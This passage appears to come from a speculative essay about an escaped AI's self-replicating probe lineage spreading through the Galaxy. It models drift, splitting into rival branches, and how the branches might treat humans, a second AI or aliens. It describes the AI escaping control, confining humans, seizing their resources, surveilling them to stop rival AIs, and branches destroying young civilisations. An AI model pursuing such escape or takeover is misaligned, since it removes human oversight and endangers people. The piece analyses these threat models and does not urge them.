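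Gaps become rare as *P* rises. In the cubic grid, a star stays empty if it is surrounded by six colonies that don't expand, which has probability (1 − *P*)⁶. This is 1.6% when *P* is 0.5, one in a million when *P* is 0.9, and one in a trillion when *P* is 0.99. Among the Galaxy's 10¹¹ stars, there would be about 100,000 such gaps when *P* is 0.9 and probably none when *P* is 0.99.

Percolation would stop a probe lineage's expansion only if about two thirds of its new colonies gave up expanding. Landis was thinking of societies whose cultures change quickly. Probes that start with the same checked program and a goal that needs more territory would rarely stop, unless learning changed their goals very soon after they arrived. Colonies that did stop would still hold their own stars, so percolation can leave some stars unclaimed without freeing any that the lineage has already taken.

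Wiley objects that the barriers wouldn't last. He ran the model again with two changes, keeping the six neighbours and *P* = 1/3 that had halted expansion in his run of the original version. In one run, each colony died after a lifetime of 20 in the model's units. When a colony in the surrounding shell died, the colonies trapped behind it could settle its star and spread outward, but if lifetimes were too short, the whole civilisation could die out first. In the other run, every colony had a 1% chance at each step of switching between expanding and not expanding, so some colony in the shell eventually started expanding again. Wiley found that any chance of switching, however small, lets expansion reach every star in the model eventually, and that the two changes together fill it faster than either alone.

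This objection is good if colonies resemble human societies, which change their minds and collapse, but weaker if they are AIs. An installation that has locked in a goal of staying where it is might never abandon that goal, and with enough upkeep the installation might last indefinitely. Such installations would be the permanent barriers that Landis assumed. A lineage could therefore be more likely than a human civilisation to leave lasting gaps, if enough of its branches lock in goals that don't call for expansion.

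The barriers would also have to be too thick for probes to fly past. At the local density of stars, a range of about 6.7 light-years gives a star five neighbours on average, and doubling the range gives it 40. If the stars are scattered at random, the threshold depends on the average number of colonising neighbours, so doubling the range cuts it to an eighth. Probes that can cross the space between galaxies could reach almost any star behind such a barrier, unless the colonies that formed it shot them down.

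Centauri Dreams describes a later three-dimensional model of emigration that also gives little support for large voids. In several runs covering 250,000 years, with a wide range of settings, the largest void inside the settled region was about 30 light-years across. At the local density of stars, a sphere of that size holds about 57 stars.

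## How a changed or divided lineage would treat later arrivals

Except in a few small voids, a later civilisation or AI would enter the territory of some branch of the lineage, and its prospects would depend on that branch.

### Who might arrive, and when

The newcomers could be humans who survived the AI's escape, a second AI built on Earth, or an alien civilisation. Humans or a second AI might launch their own probes within a few centuries. If the installations around Earth rebuild themselves every 500 years, they would have done so only twice in 1,000 years, which leaves little time for their goals to drift. Aliens might not arrive until after hundreds of thousands of rebuilds.

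| Later arrival | United lineage with its original goal | Lineage that has drifted as a whole | Lineage split into rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving humans | It probably confines them or takes their material | Their treatment could change everywhere at once | Their fate depends on the branch around Earth |
| Second AI from Earth | It has strong reason to stop the AI early | This matters only if the AI launches late or survives for a long time | One branch might want the AI as an ally |
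| Alien civilisation | It follows one policy along the whole border | It follows one policy, which the original goal no longer predicts | Policy differs from one stretch of border to the next |

The kind of dominant institution Forethought describes would use surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle empty space. A united lineage would have the same reasons to stop humans from launching probes. It would have more reason to fear a second AI, which might come from the same laboratory and know the weaknesses in the lineage's design.

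Some civilisations would never arise. The astronomer and novelist David Brin argues in *Xenology* that a technological settlement on a living planet probably prevents a native intelligent species from evolving for as long as the settlers stay. He guesses that small, hardy animals need about 65 million years to produce a civilisation, the time since the dinosaurs died out. The empty strips between hostile branches could therefore produce new civilisations, but only if the standoff lasted that long and the weapons spared the planets.

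### Allies, bystanders and broken promises

Newcomers have more to offer a divided lineage than a united one. Suppose two rival branches each have a strength of 100 and the newcomers have a strength of 5. Either branch would gain a lead by recruiting them, and might offer them stars or technology in return. The same newcomers would add only 2.5% to a united lineage with a strength of 200, which might have no enemy to use them against. Chen and colleagues briefly consider probes that contact and collaborate with probes from another civilisation.

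But they also expect probes from different civilisations to treat each other as raw material. A branch could consume strangers without the mutation that turns a probe against its relatives, because it never recognised the strangers as its own kind.

An alliance also makes the newcomers a target for the other side, and they lose much of their value as allies when the war ends. Even neutral newcomers could be harmed. Brin imagines settlers in space fighting settlers on a planet by steering asteroids into the planet, which also kills its animals. Rival branches would already have weapons when the newcomers arrived, whereas a united lineage with no enemies might have built few.

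A divided lineage's promises are also harder to rely on. A united lineage with a stable policy can offer one treaty that holds everywhere, but a branch of a divided lineage can promise safety only in its own territory. If a ship has to cross the territory of five branches, and each independently has a 90% chance of honouring an agreement to let it pass, the chance of a safe journey is 59%. A treaty can also end when another branch conquers the one that made it.

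Drift in the lineage as a whole could undermine a treaty less noticeably, because every installation might still store the exact text but come to read it differently. An agreement to leave "humans" alone might no longer protect people who had changed their bodies or moved their minds into computers.

### Deadly probes

*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) considers a Galaxy in which self-replicating probes destroy other civilisations. *Xenology* describes two ways this could begin. In the first, which Brin takes from Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, a civilisation releases the machines by accident. In the second, which is Gregory Benford's, a paranoid species sends them out to prevent competition. Benford's probes fill the Galaxy, wait for new radio signals, and bomb the source.

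Copying errors are not the cause in either version. According to *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of the 1983 paper, Brin raises mutation separately, as a reason cautious civilisations might not launch probes at all. But the two ideas are easy to combine. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences* suggests that radiation during a long flight could alter a probe's AI, which might then make choices its senders never intended.

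A hash check would catch almost all random damage of that kind, so learning is a more likely cause. For example, if a branch has fought its relatives for a million years, its installations might learn that an unexplained radio signal usually comes before an attack, and begin striking the source at once. They would then destroy a young civilisation nearby when it invented radio. The original AI never wanted this. The hostility would result from the split, because the branch adopted the policy to defend itself against other probes.

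One deadly branch could be enough to threaten later arrivals, since it would only have to get a weapon past its relatives, not conquer them. According to Centauri Dreams, Brin argued similarly that if one civilisation out of a vast number launches self-replicating probes, the restraint of all the others makes no difference. The lecturer's summary uses the example of one paranoid civilisation in 10,000. If each of 10,000 branches of a lineage independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning deadly, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

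In a passage from the 1983 paper quoted by Science Frontiers, Brin also imagines a more hopeful case, in which an old, long-lived species teaches later spacefarers to respect young life. Earth would then hear nothing because older civilisations were keeping quiet to avoid disturbing younger ones. In a probe lineage, one tolerant branch might protect newcomers and persuade its neighbours to do the same, but it would need to be strong enough to survive among the hostile branches.

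### The chance of a tolerant region

As a simple model of division, suppose the lineage's territory is split into *K* equal regions, each of which independently becomes tolerant with probability *p*. The probes in a tolerant region are willing to let newcomers live there and keep some resources.

The expected share of tolerant territory is *p* for any *K*, but the chance that at least one region is tolerant is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which rises quickly as *K* grows. The table uses *p* = 1%, an invented figure.

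| Number of regions | Expected tolerant share | Chance of at least one tolerant region | Average tolerant share when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% | 1% |

A divided lineage is therefore likely to welcome newcomers somewhere, while an undivided one has a small chance of welcoming them everywhere. Division greatly helps newcomers who need only one refuge, since a hundredth of the Galaxy still contains about a billion stars. It does not help those who want to maximize the territory they can expect on average.

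A tolerant region elsewhere in the Galaxy, though, helps newcomers only if they can reach it or it can protect them from a distance. Humans on Earth can't choose which branch surrounds them, so their chance of having a tolerant neighbour is 1% in every row of the table. Aliens who arrive with their own fast probes have more choice.

The regions are also unlikely to be independent, because changes in the first few colonies can spread widely. If 100 regions all descend from six early colonies and keep those colonies' attitudes, the lineage has had only six chances to become tolerant. The chance of at least one tolerant region then falls from 63% to 5.9%, although the expected share of tolerant regions is still 1%. If the original AI was hostile and its methods for preserving goals work perfectly, *p* is zero and division doesn't improve the odds of a tolerant region.

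Hostile neighbours also reduce the expected share. If they had a 1% chance of overrunning a tolerant region in any million years, fewer than one in 100 of the original tolerant regions would survive after 488 million years. The chance that any of the 100 regions was tolerant at the start and still free would be about 0.7%.

Hostile regions might also become tolerant. If each has a 0.01% chance of doing so in any million years, and each tolerant region has a 1% chance of turning hostile, the tolerant share settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or about 1%. A refuge would last 100 million years on average, which is a long time for humans but short compared with the life of the lineage.

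If the original AI was tolerant, the same formula shows that division raises the risk to newcomers. If each of 100 regions has an independent 1% chance of turning hostile, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A hostile region may threaten newcomers everywhere or only within its own borders, depending on how easily it can attack the other regions.

### Whether drift leads towards human values

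*Value is Fragile* gives reason to doubt that a lineage that keeps changing would eventually reach something like human values. Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. Human values have many parts, and losing just one can ruin the result. In his example, a mind that has nearly all of them but lacks boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

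He also argues that lost values would not come back by themselves. Humans dislike repetition because of the particular way they evolved. Another mind could explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option it had found. It would see no mistake to correct, because it would be doing well by the standard of its own goal.

A toy calculation supports him as far as random drift is concerned. Treat each possible goal as a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each thing an agent might care about. Let *D* be the distance from the lineage's goal to human values, and suppose that each change moves the goal a distance *s* in a random direction. After *n* changes, the average squared distance from human values is

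*D*² + *ns*².

If *D* is 10 and *s* is 1, the typical distance grows to about 14 after 100 changes and about 100 after 10,000. A single change brings the goal closer almost half the time, but the gains don't last because nothing holds the goal there. An AI that started close to human values, perhaps because it had learned from human text, would drift away from them too.

Splitting gives the lineage more chances to arrive at a human goal, but probably not enough. If a goal needs 20 separate features to count as human, and each has a 10% chance of appearing, all 20 appear together once in 10²⁰ attempts. With one independent attempt at each of the Galaxy's 10¹¹ stars, the chance of any success is about one in a billion. These figures are also invented, and the features may tend to appear together, which would raise the chance.

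Critics dispute how fragile values are. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises the sum of a complete human utility function, *U*, and some other utility function, *W*. The post argues that this AI would still produce a good world if one unit of utility is a small amount on the scale of *U*. For example, if *W* can vary by no more than one unit, any outcome that loses more than one unit of *U* has a lower total than the outcome with the highest *U*, so the AI won't choose it. The post concludes that values are fragile while someone is trying to define them but fairly robust after that.

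This is reassuring about a lineage that starts with the whole of human value and picks up an extra interest, but less so about a misaligned AI, whose goal may never have included *U*.

Another objection, from a reader's reply to the post, is that things can exist in large quantities without anyone trying to maximise them, as carbon dioxide does in the modern economy. People may also value some things, such as autonomy, mainly because they are useful, and an AI might preserve those without caring about them for their own sake. A lineage might likewise keep accurate records and trade honestly because doing so helps it build computers.

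Some drift is not random. Forethought considers it possible that careful reflection brings different agents to similar conclusions. This might happen because there are moral facts to discover, or because agents choose to cooperate with distant agents who reason alike. Either kind of convergence could make a lineage kinder to newcomers.

### Tolerance without shared values

The lineage may leave newcomers alone even if it doesn't share their values. A branch that wants only computers might spare humans because fighting them would use more resources than their star would provide, or because they had something to trade. One star is about a hundred-billionth of the Galaxy's stars, so a very slight preference for leaving its inhabitants alone could be enough. A branch with no such preference and nothing to fear would take the star, because it would still gain a little from it. Drift could also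 add a slight preference for something that harms newcomers, such as keeping them as specimens.

Tolerance is a much simpler target than human values as a whole. A branch that lets humans run their own affairs doesn't need to understand boredom, friendship or discovery, because the humans supply those themselves. It does need workable definitions of "newcomer" and "leaving them alone", and both could drift.

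Shared values don't guarantee tolerance either. A branch might want what humans want, such as safety and plenty for its own members, and fight humans for the same planets. Even exact copies can become rivals if each has goals about itself. A branch that sincerely valued human welfare might still decide to govern humans instead of leaving them free.

Tolerance may also be less common at the frontier than behind it. Brin expects selfish settlers to expand faster than restrained ones, who can't impose their traditions on distant colonies. If he is right, aliens from outside would first meet the branches least likely to welcome them, while humans would deal with older branches near home. Frontier branches that had only postponed their other goals could be an exception.

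### When the lineage might meet aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when such a meeting would happen. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, prevent others like themselves from arising there, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. A successful probe lineage from Earth would probably count as grabby.

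Their model has three parameters. The first is a power, *n*, that reflects how many very unlikely steps evolution must take to produce such a civilisation. The chance that all the steps have happened by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*, so when *n* is 6, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. The second parameter sets how often civilisations appear, and Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating humanity's date as a typical starting date. The third is the speed of expansion. Slowly expanding civilisations would probably be visible as huge patches in the sky, and astronomers see none, so speeds above half that of light are more likely under the model.

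The power law also makes humanity look surprisingly early. More than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any advanced life that evolves in unoccupied space must appear before then.

They estimate that these civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that Earth's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The table gives their results for two settings, along with how many times an installation would have been rebuilt at a rate of one rebuild every 500 years.

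| Chance that the meeting has happened | *n* = 6, half light speed | *n* = 12, three-quarters of light speed | Rebuilds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years | 12,000 to 38,000 |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years | 380,000 to 980,000 |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years | 1.8 to 4.5 million |

The lineage would thus have had a long time to drift and divide before most of these meetings. A slow lineage would have even longer. If it barely moved while the aliens expanded at their usual speed, the aliens would have to cross the whole gap, which would take about twice as long. The lineage would also hold far less territory.

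Hanson and colleagues' dates depend heavily on the idea of unlikely steps. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may be no such steps. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* describes a related view, in which complex life came late because Earth's environment took so long to become suitable. It still presents the hard-steps model as attractive, partly because the model gives the simplest explanation for why nobody has found other intelligent life. If the critics are right, the dates lose much of their support.

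*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* questions the assumption that expansion would be visible. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expansion isn't visible, we can't infer the aliens' speed from an empty sky. This affects their estimates of territory more than their dates. In their model, civilisations that expand at half the speed also start half as far apart, so they meet at the same time but each holds only an eighth of the volume.

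### Whether division would make an alien meeting worse

Hanson and colleagues do not predict whether two civilisations that meet would fight or keep a peaceful border. In a fight, a united lineage could send help from other regions, but it would take a long time to arrive. If the request travels at light speed and the reinforcements at half that speed, help from *d* light-years away arrives 3*d* years after the request is sent.

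A galaxy at the border that can hold out for 30 million years can therefore get help from up to 10 million light-years away. Hanson and colleagues' figure for the density of galaxies puts only about four within that range on the lineage's side. If the galaxy held out for 300 million years, help could reach it from only about 4,200. A branch with a few thousand galaxies behind the border could therefore support a border galaxy almost as well as a lineage with millions. Division inside a single galaxy would weaken defense more, because help can cross the Milky Way in 300,000 years.

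Division could also protect the lineage from attacks on its software. Suppose the aliens have a 10% chance of finding a fatal flaw in any one program. If every installation runs the same program, there is a 10% chance that they can destroy the whole lineage. If 100 equal branches run independently designed programs, the expected loss is still 10% of the lineage, but the chance of losing everything is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Any old code that the branches still share weakens this protection. A branch that wanted its rivals destroyed might even tell the aliens where to look for flaws in the rivals' programs.
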